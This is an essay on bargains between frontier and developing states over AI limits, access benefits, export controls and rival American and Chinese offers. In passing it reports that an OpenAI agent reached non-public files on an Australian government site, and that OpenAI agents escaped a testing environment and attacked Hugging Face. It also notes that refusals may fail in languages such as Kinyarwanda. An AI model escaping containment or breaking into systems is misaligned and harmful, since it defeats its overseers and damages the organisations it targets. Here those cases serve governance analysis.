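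Developing states have good reason to test models locally. *The New Delhi Declaration will help the Global South fight AI colonialism* (2026), an editorial in the United Arab Emirates newspaper The National, mentions facial recognition that is less accurate on darker skin and translation software that performs poorly in languages underrepresented in its training data. Safety measures could have similar gaps. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Kinyarwanda, and a laboratory in Kigali would be more likely to notice than one in San Francisco.

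Testing would also be one of the easier benefits to provide under a limit, because a laboratory can test a model through hosted access, without owning the weights or a cluster large enough to train a rival model. Some tests would be sensitive, since they could show a team how to get a model to help with a cyberattack, and attackers could use the same knowledge. A frontier state could restrict those tests to vetted staff.

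The laboratory would be more useful for enforcing some kinds of limit than others. O'Keefe's standards apply to models with dangerous capabilities, so someone has to test for those capabilities, and African governments might trust the results more if Africans had taken part in the testing. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP needs no such test, because inspectors only have to establish how much computing a developer used. The laboratory could still check permitted models for reliability, but it would not help decide which training runs were lawful.

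Local testers might also disagree with the frontier states. Their government would have grounds to ask for a looser rule if they found a restricted model less dangerous than its developer claimed, or a stricter one if they found a danger that others had missed. Frontier states that paid for the laboratory would have to accept either result, or its findings would have little influence.

Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, made a broader case for capacity at the same event. He said Africa should not become a continent that only consumes AI built elsewhere. He added that not every country needed its own frontier model, as long as it had enough technical and institutional capacity to make meaningful choices about the AI it used. A strict limit could be reconciled with this kind of technological self-determination much more easily than with a right for every country to train large models.

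### A say in the rules

Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council on 23 September that developing countries could not be reduced to "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and should not merely receive standards they had not adequately helped to shape. John Briceño, prime minister of Belize, told the UN that poorly governed AI could leave developing countries dependent on technologies and rules designed elsewhere.

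India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, applied the same idea to international affairs in general when he urged the Group of 77 to help the Global South move "from being rule-takers to rule-shapers" (The Tribune, *India calls for greater Global South voice, UNSC reform*, 2026). A year earlier, BRICS foreign ministers had called for AI governance under the UN in which developing countries take a meaningful part (SAnews, *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance*, 2025).

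A frontier state can offer developing states a say in the rules without giving up any chips, and this could reduce the other benefits they need in return for their support. In the invented example, the developing state needed benefits worth more than 6. If its government valued a real vote on the threshold at 2, other benefits worth just over 4 would be enough, although the government could later use that vote to raise the threshold.

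Developing states don't all want the same forum for discussing AI. On 25 November 2026, a UN committee approved a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military uses of AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, and the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Even if all 79 votes in favour came from the Group of 77, more than 50 of its members did not support the draft. The vote is weak evidence of their views on limits, since a government can want strict rules and still prefer to negotiate them outside the UN.

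### Has any government made its support conditional on access?

None of these declarations and speeches contains an offer to support a limit on catastrophic AI risk in return for access, or a refusal to support one without it. A few governments came close to making such an offer or refusal.

Nsengiyumva probably came closest. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow capability gains in their best models. Nsengiyumva called this "the right instinct", but said that a pace chosen by a handful of companies and countries was "not a pace the world has agreed to". He added that AI governance was not inclusive if only those building the technology could judge it.

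Nsengiyumva asked for testing capacity and a say in setting the pace. He named no limit and promised no support, though one could reasonably infer that Rwanda might support a slower pace if it helped set it. If Rwanda would give its support in exchange for benefits, a subsidised model alone may not be enough.

Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, wrote with Finlay (2026) that developers should release new AI systems only after independent testers have checked them against agreed capability thresholds. Their article, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, also proposes a trust fund to help poorer countries take part in the UN's discussions, but doesn't make support for testing depend on it. Costa Rica is a borderline example of a developing state, since its income is close to the World Bank's threshold for high-income countries, and an opinion article commits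 its government to very little. Still, the article is a counterexample to the idea that such governments will back limits only in exchange for access.

South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, told the Brics summit that he supported Amodei's call for external checks and government oversight of AI companies. In the same speech he said that AI could help reduce poverty and transform medicine, education and farming. The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all* quotes his conclusion that "we should therefore neither fear AI nor approach it recklessly". President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil told the UN General Assembly that technology companies were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and that failing to regulate them and AI would be an unforgivable omission, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

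These leaders want both safety and access, and they did not present one as something given in exchange for the other. This gives some support to Abungu and colleagues' view that developing states have their own reasons to want limits. Recent incidents may have strengthened those reasons. Australia, which also builds no frontier models, disclosed during the September meetings that an OpenAI agent had got into one of its government websites in June and reached non-public files.

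But these governments were mostly supporting rules that others would have to follow. Pre-release tests and audits would mainly burden companies in the United States and China, so Rwanda or South Africa would give up little by supporting them. By Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's measure of depth, cancelling a national computing cluster or opening a country's data centres to inspectors would count for more.

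The limits under discussion in September were also loose or undefined, and a country could support all of them and still reject a ceiling on training. Amodei asked the Security Council for common testing standards, better verification, a system for reporting serious incidents and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Guterres wanted a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight.

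### Who treats limits as a barrier?

The clearest opposition came from a frontier state, the United States. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international bodies should share good practices and help countries build their own capacity instead of creating a global regulatory scheme. The United States thus supports capacity building, one of the things developing states ask for, but opposes the kind of agreement that would offer it in exchange for their support of AI limits.

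China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked governments to give equal importance to development and security. That position allows some limits, but a government could use it to reject any particular limit as too harmful to development.

There is less evidence that developing states see limits as a barrier. In their 2025 statement, the BRICS countries opposed AI standards that would become barriers to trade, according to TechAfrica News. An exporter in Ethiopia might fear that a small company couldn't afford a foreign safety certificate. Such an objection to expensive or discriminatory standards is reasonable, and it doesn't imply opposition to a rule that affects only the largest training runs. Help with certification might be enough to change a government's mind in such disputes.

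The Irish Times draws a sharper contrast between a West that worries about extinction and developing countries that want AI now, mainly for manufacturing, farming, health and public services. Ramaphosa's speech fits this contrast poorly, because he both wanted the technology and supported outside checks on the companies that make it. Many of these uses might also be possible with models that a strict limit would permit, though nobody has established how many.

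Developing states have some reason to suspect the motives behind a limit. Amodei's essay on pacing also urged Washington to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, and said that any global decision should be made in a way that "protects the lead of the US and its allies". Ethiopia's government could agree with Amodei about the danger and still suspect that the limit would preserve American dominance. Giving developing states more access would not fully answer this objection, but applying the limit equally to American laboratories might.

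Restrictions can also leave a country less able to defend itself. Clément Delangue co-founded Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. He told the Security Council how the company had fought off an attack by OpenAI's agents. It relied partly on a Chinese model because comparable American tools had tighter restrictions. An official protecting Ghana's power grid could cite this case when asking for unrestricted models, unless Ghana could count on getting vetted access quickly during an attack.

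### What the lack of conditional offers can show

Governments may have asked for nothing in return because nobody had made them an offer. RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reports that the Security Council meeting ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of development. A government willing to accept inspections in exchange for a data centre would have had nobody to negotiate with, particularly while the United States was rejecting global controls altogether.

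Developing states can also have tactical reasons not to say what they want in exchange for supporting a limit on AI. If Kenya, for example, announced that it would support a limit unconditionally, it would lose the chance to get something in return, but if it demanded a lot too early, it might look unconcerned about a danger to everyone. Diplomats might therefore praise both safety and access to AI in public and save the terms of a trade for private talks.

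In other treaty negotiations, developing states made their conditions explicit once the obligations were specific. China and India stayed out of the ozone treaty until its members created a fund, and developing countries have demanded guaranteed benefits in the talks on the Pandemic Agreement. The AI debate in 2026 was at a much earlier stage, and no government had to decide whether to accept a specific compute limit in FLOP. The lack of conditional offers is therefore weak evidence that developing states would support AI limits unconditionally.

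It is also weak evidence for Stauffacher's claim that binding limits depend on access. The demand for access is real, but Brics leaders were already calling for open-source AI in July 2025, more than a year before Amodei's call to slow down. They would probably have kept asking for it even if nobody had proposed a limit. Anyone who counts every request for computing power as a condition for supporting safety rules will overestimate how much support for those rules would grow if the requests were granted.

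Governments' attention to AI in September shows that many want to take part. Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired the General Assembly debate, said 128 delegations had raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier. But a delegation can raise AI to ask for a training centre, criticise a technology company or warn about extinction, so the total doesn't show how many support limits.

Negotiators could run a better test by asking the governments of similar states whether they would accept a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP with inspections, first without benefits and then with a specific package. They could vary the package, offering some states money and others a testing centre or a vote. Governments would still answer partly for tactical reasons, but they would be responding to a limit that could affect their own plans.

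### Making safety the price of market access

Some developing states could themselves use access to their markets as leverage. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) proposes that countries such as India, Brazil, South Africa, Japan, South Korea and the members of the EU open their combined markets only to AI companies that pass safety tests before deployment and accept independent audits. Participating governments could also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system, and agree on red lines for frontier AI before a June 2027 summit in Geneva.

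This reverses the benefit-sharing bargain, because frontier companies would want access to customers and the countries that buy AI would set the conditions for it. The idea resembles the trade restrictions that Trager and colleagues propose, except that a group of buyers could begin without the United States or China. It would also give India and Brazil a role in shaping the rules, which many developing states have asked for.

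The buyers would have to stay together. As an invented example, suppose that meeting the safety requirements costs a company 5, and that the participating markets are worth 9 to it in total, with the largest worth 3 and the second largest worth 2. No country could impose the requirements alone, because the company would leave that country's market rather than comply. Together they could, even if the largest market dropped out, because the others would still be worth 6. If the second largest also dropped out, the remaining markets would be worth only 4 and the company would have no commercial reason to comply.

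Each government would be tempted to leave, since its hospitals and businesses would be waiting for the new model. The United States might also threaten tariffs against countries that kept American products out. Staying would be much better evidence of a government's priorities than a speech, because it would mean giving up some access for the sake of safety.

Small and poor countries would have little leverage of their own. Rwanda's market is unlikely to change OpenAI's plans, but its proposed testing centre could contribute to the shared facilities. Rwandans would benefit if companies made the same safer product for everyone, but companies could instead offer a tested version to participating countries and an untested one, which might be riskier, elsewhere.

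Market access also gives buyers less control over models that companies haven't released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a testing environment, so a rule that only checked products before sale would not have stopped them. Buyers could also demand audits of a company's internal work, but that would intrude much further into its business. It still wouldn't affect a laboratory that didn't need their customers.

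Open-weight models are even harder to control this way, because their developers may not be selling anything. India could bar its ministries from using an untested model, but it would struggle to stop a programmer in Bengaluru from downloading one.

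## Would promises of access be kept, and do rival offers undercut them?

A programmer who has downloaded a model can keep it whatever happens between governments, but most other forms of access depend on the provider continuing to keep a promise. A government that accepts a limit in return for access may worry that the frontier state will withdraw it once it has the government's support. The frontier state may worry that the recipient will take the technology and then drop the limit. Economists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would gain from the exchange, but whoever receives first has less reason to deliver afterwards.

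### Which side bears the risk

Who has to trust whom depends largely on the form of the benefit. In the invented example, a strict limit leaves a developing state worse off by 6 a year, so access worth 7 a year leaves it better off by 1 overall. If the access is a hosted service and the state breaks the limit, the provider cuts off the service and the state loses that gain of 1, so it has a reason to stay in the bargain.

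Now suppose the access consists of chips and trained engineers, also worth 7 a year, which the state keeps even if it leaves the agreement. It gets 1 a year by staying and 7 by leaving. Unless it fears punishment or values its reputation, it will leave.

Hosted access therefore solves the giver's problem but makes the recipient's worse. Suppose the recipient sees a 30% chance each year that the giver will suspend the service over an unrelated dispute, while the recipient still has to obey the limit. Access worth 7 is then worth only 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 on average, which is less than the 6 the recipient needs. The giver would have to offer access worth about 8.6 to make up for the risk of suspension.

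A supplier can also withdraw part of a benefit without announcing it. Justen's essay on what the US government might trade lists several controls a supplier could use, such as offering an older model, filtering its answers, slowing it down or restricting how many copies run at once. These are sensible safety measures that also let a supplier give less without formally breaking its word. A finance ministry can count a cash payment, but it would have trouble proving that its model had become worse than promised unless the treaty specified the model's generation, its speed and the volume of use.

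A partial solution is to permanently give away only things that can't be used to breach the limit, such as money, power lines and internet cables, and to keep control of everything else. The recipient would then still have something in return for its support if the hosted service stopped. But the giver couldn't take the power lines back if the recipient broke the limit, so it would still need to provide a hosted service that the recipient wouldn't want to lose.

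### The record of earlier promises

Developing states have decades of experience with promises from rich countries. In 1970 the UN General Assembly called on economically advanced countries to make their "best efforts" to give 0.7% of national income in aid by the mid-1970s, a target the United States never accepted. In 2024 the main donors gave 0.33%, according to the OECD, and only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden reached the target.

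Rich countries promised in 2009 to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries deal with climate change. The OECD counted about $83 billion in 2020 and found that donors first passed $100 billion in 2022, two years late. More than two-thirds of the public money that year was loans. The pledge had an amount and a date, which the AI treaty drafts lack, but it didn't fix each country's share or define what would count. The ozone fund settled both questions: donors contribute according to the UN's scale of payments, and the fund covers agreed extra costs. It has paid out most of what donors pledged.

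Donors can also stop aid suddenly for reasons that have nothing to do with the recipient. Clinics that had not broken any agreement lost their funding after President Trump froze most American foreign aid for a review in January 2025 and the government's main aid agency, USAID, closed that July.

Recipients of AI access would probably watch American chip rules most closely, which have changed direction twice since the start of 2025. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 capped exports of computing power to most of the world (Egan, *Global Compute and National Security*, 2025). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). That month it also announced a partnership with the United Arab Emirates that included imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

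Since 19 November 2026, another rule has required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and officials can add more countries. The rule also covers the Emirates, with an exception for dealings among preapproved organisations, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Even chips that a country already has may need new permission. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the example of a foreign data centre that starts renting large amounts of computing power to companies based in China.

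The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that these controls are meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. But an official in Jakarta could reasonably conclude that Indonesia's access depends on American elections and on Washington's quarrel with Beijing.

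### Could institutions make the promise credible?

Justen suggests several ways to make such commitments more believable, including starting with small, reversible steps. For example, a frontier state might subsidise model subscriptions for a year while the recipient set up a register of its AI chips, and both could then move to reserved computing time and regular inspections. Neither side would lose much if the other stopped early. This works less well for irreversible benefits, so the parties would have to leave those until last or exclude them.

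Outside verification could help too. Justen compares it to the IAEA's inspections, which mainly check what recipients do. A benefit-sharing bargain would also need outside checks on the provider. An agency could record how long a service was unavailable and judge whether the provider had suspended it because of a real violation.

Another possibility is escrow, in which each side would leave something valuable with a neutral party and lose it by breaking the agreement. Justen calls the idea speculative, but governments have used escrow to settle disputes in which neither side trusted the other. In 1981 the United States put about $8 billion of Iran's frozen assets into an escrow account at the Bank of England. The money could be released once Algeria certified that Iran had freed its American hostages.

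In an AI bargain, the frontier state could deposit enough to pay the recipient 7 for each year it suspended access without good cause. In the example above, the recipient would then no longer need compensation for the 30% chance of suspension. A poor country might have little to deposit in return, so the frontier state would still rely on its power to cut off access. Both sides would also have to accept the neutral party's decision about what counted as good cause.

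A formal treaty would be harder to reverse than an agency's rule on chips. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty. But Congress would still have to vote for any money, and presidents can withdraw the country from treaties. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote.

Justen doubts that any of these remedies would bind a state with a decisive lead in AI. Such a state might gain enormous wealth, new weapons and perhaps protection against nuclear attack, and could then break its promises without consequence. Other governments might foresee this and refuse a deal that would otherwise suit everyone, a problem Justen leaves unsolved.

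His worry applies most directly to China, which would be giving up a chance to compete. Malawi already can't punish the United States for breaking a promise. It has to rely on American officials caring about their reputation with other countries, or fearing that Malawi will turn to another supplier. A decisive lead could remove both protections, since the leader might no longer need anyone's cooperation or have a serious competitor.

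A strict limit that also bound frontier states would address this better than escrow, because it would make a decisive lead less likely. If the limit bound only the recipients, they would be helping the giver reach a position where it no longer had to keep its promises.

### Is conditional access coercion?

Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to push weaker ones into policies against their interests. The obvious reply is that every treaty sets conditions. The Montreal Protocol's ozone fund doesn't pay countries that stay outside the treaty, and few people would call that coercion. A country that dislikes the terms can refuse and be no worse off than before.

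This reply works when the offer adds to what a country already has, but it is much weaker when the giver has first taken something away. The November chip rule is a difficult case because the five newly listed countries did not need these licences before it took effect. The American government now offers priority handling of export licences to companies it has selected to sell AI abroad, so an Indonesian buyer may find it easiest to get chips as part of a package that Washington has approved. Indonesia's choices have narrowed, even if American officials are sincere about smuggling and rented chips.

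It also matters whether the condition is related to the danger. Requiring a recipient to let inspectors count its shared chips is closely related to preventing misuse, but requiring it to vote with the giver at the UN is not. The threatened penalties can be unrelated too. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department could impose import restrictions, among other measures, on countries that tolerate evasion of the new rule. A furniture maker, for example, could then lose American customers because of who was renting a data centre in its country.

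Frontier states could better answer the charge of coercion if they accepted the same limit and let recipients help write it. A developing state might still feel pressure to sign, as many small countries do in trade talks, but it would be agreeing to a common rule rather than one imposed by other countries.

### What the United States and the G7 are offering

The main American offer in 2026 is the American AI Exports Program. In April, the U.S. Department of Commerce invited groups of companies to assemble packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for foreign buyers (*Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals*, 2026). The department announced the first 33 groups on 16 November, the day officials released the chip rule (IT之家, *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*).

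This programme is conditional on alignment with the United States. Companies had to explain how their proposals would advance American national interests, and officials reviewed the proposals against security and foreign-policy goals. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) notes that the programme excludes Chinese companies and technology. The announced terms include cybersecurity but no commitment by the buyer's government to support any limit on advanced AI.

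Much of the AI exports programme may not be benefit sharing. Selection brings government support but not an export contract, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*, so a foreign customer still has to buy the package. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the programme should be used for economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

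Federal financing could help poorer buyers, but a loan adds to a government's debt. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) points out that high public debt already leaves many developing countries little room for expensive AI policies.

Pax Silica is an American-led coalition that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) counts fifteen signatories to its declaration by June. Members contribute things like chip manufacturing, energy, minerals or investment, and take part in joint projects. In August the State Department added a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). These arrangements again reward countries that align with the United States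 and have something useful to contribute, which a poor country without important minerals or factories may not have.

*A Peace Etched in Silicon* treats dependence on American chips, cloud services and models as one of the coalition's strengths, because a country that builds on them would face high switching costs for decades. Those costs could help enforce a limit if the supplier made continued service conditional on obeying it. But a supplier can also add conditions or raise prices once its customer can't easily leave. The essay itself warns that treating partners as vassals would provoke a backlash.

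Stan (2026), in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, reports that in June leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models. The phrase leaves open how a government would earn that trust. It might have to protect its data centres and check who uses the models, which would be a safety condition, or it might have to side with America against China. A developing state could work towards the first condition, but meeting the second might mean losing an important trading partner.

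### What China is offering

A country can use Chinese open-weight models without supporting a limit or making any political promise. In July, President Xi Jinping also announced 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). That would be about 37 places for each of the 134 members of the Group of 77 if they were spread evenly. At the Brics summit in September, Xi promised more courses and an open-source AI community for Brics countries, The Irish Times reported.

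China's main diplomatic offer is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Indonesia, Pakistan and Laos among the founding members, and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Togo, Vietnam and three others signed two weeks later. The agreement aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but Xinhua's summary mentions no limit that members must accept.

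China still gains customers, goodwill and influence in return, including influence over an organisation in which it could later propose rules. Xi presented WAICO as a response to the Global South's wishes, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He has also called for AI to remain under human control, but so far he has not publicly made the training places or the open models depend on other countries' support for a particular limit.

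The Chinese offer is very credible for models that are already public, but less so for future ones. A company can stop publishing its best models at any time, and no treaty would entitle a government that had relied on free upgrades to keep getting them. Open models also need chips to run, so American export controls can still affect how much use a country gets from Chinese models.

| Offer in 2026 | What a recipient could get | Condition |
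|---|---|---|
| American AI Exports Program | Packages to buy, with help from American officials and possibly financing | Fit with American security and foreign policy; no Chinese technology |
| Pax Silica | Joint projects and faster trade in AI goods | Alignment, and usually something to contribute to the supply chain |
| G7 discussion of trusted partners | Access to leading American models | Trust, which could mean safe handling, political alignment or both |
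| Chinese open-weight models | Models to download and adapt | None apart from the licence |
| Chinese training places | Courses and seminars | No AI limit announced |
| WAICO | Membership of a cooperation organisation | Signing the founding agreement; no AI limit in the published summary |

None of these is a benefit-sharing bargain of the kind O'Keefe imagined in Chips for Peace, but the November chip rule contains some provisions that such a bargain would need. It applies when a data centre provides restricted companies with more than the computing power of about 750 H100 chips. On the assumptions used earlier, a cluster of that size would take roughly 39 days to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling that Scher and colleagues proposed. Exporters must keep records of how data centres check their customers, and these records would also help inspectors find large training runs.

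But the rule depends on where the customer comes from, regardless of what it does with the chips. An American company could rent the same computers in Malaysia and train a model of any size without breaching it. As Holland & Knight point out, the rule also removes the Biden administration's control on exporting the weights of advanced models. That control was closer to a limit on dangerous AI than anything the exports programme requires.

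### How a rival offer raises the price

An unconditional offer improves what a developing state gets if it doesn't join a limit. In the invented example, the state would join a strict limit for anything worth more than 6. Suppose a rival supplier offers it access worth 3 without asking for support, and the limit would forbid the state to use that access. Joining would then mean losing this 3 as well, so the state would need more than 9 to join, and the original offer of 7 would no longer be enough.

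A rival can force the first supplier to offer more even if the limit allows the rival's technology. Suppose the first supplier offers benefits worth 7, but the state can get 3 of that from the rival anyway. The offer then adds only 4, and the supplier would have to add another 2 in benefits that the rival doesn't provide before the state had any reason to join.

Rival offers don't always have this effect. If a Chinese model for local languages is legal under the limit and an American medical service does something different, the state can accept both. The Chinese offer would leave the price at 6. It might also help the limit by showing the state how much it can do with permitted models.

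The greater danger to a limit is that suppliers will compete for customers by dropping the condition that they accept it. Suppose the United States and China both want Indonesia as a customer. The limit leaves Indonesia worse off by 6 before any payment, so dropping the condition is worth as much to Indonesia as another 6 in benefits. A government focused on winning customers will therefore be tempted to drop the condition before spending more money.

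Strict terms can also push customers away. Egan warns that relying too much on restrictions could alienate American allies and encourage other countries to build alternative supply chains. She would keep the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies while supplying less powerful computing to partners elsewhere. Her main aim is American leadership, but the same division could work under an AI limit, as long as the computing supplied to partners stayed below the limit and the United States obeyed it too.

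Some recipients might also try to win better terms. Justen notes that a state may speed up its AI programme if it expects others to reward it for slowing down. A rival supplier of chips would make the threat to speed up more believable.

### Agreeing on conditions first

Frontier states could avoid this competition by agreeing on minimum safety conditions before making offers to anyone else. Nuclear suppliers did something similar after India's 1974 nuclear test. Rich countries have also coordinated their subsidised loans to foreign buyers under an OECD arrangement since 1978. China doesn't take part, so the arrangement does much less to limit competition between Chinese and American exporters.

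An AI agreement could be limited to conditions related to danger. For example, both governments might require data centres to identify customers from any country who rent enough chips for a very large training run. Suppliers would still compete on price, financing and model quality. If they agreed on those too, developing states would have good reason to call them a cartel.

Each side would have to give up something it values. China would have to stop its companies from publishing the most dangerous models, although open weights are one of its most attractive offers. The United States would have to apply the rules to American companies as well as Chinese ones. Even then, a safety condition would become effective only as better models replaced those already published.

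In September, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue covers AI's benefits as well as its risks (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), so officials could use it to discuss access for other countries.

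Published accounts don't show that they have done so. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included this. The reported agreement concerns the two countries' own armed forces and sets no terms for what either may supply to a developing state.

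The leaders also disagreed about regulation that week. Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump repeated his opposition to "globalist" regulation, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The new American chip rule had come out three days before their meeting. Chinese officials could easily see a proposal for common conditions on other countries' access as another attempt to keep Chinese companies out of foreign data centres.
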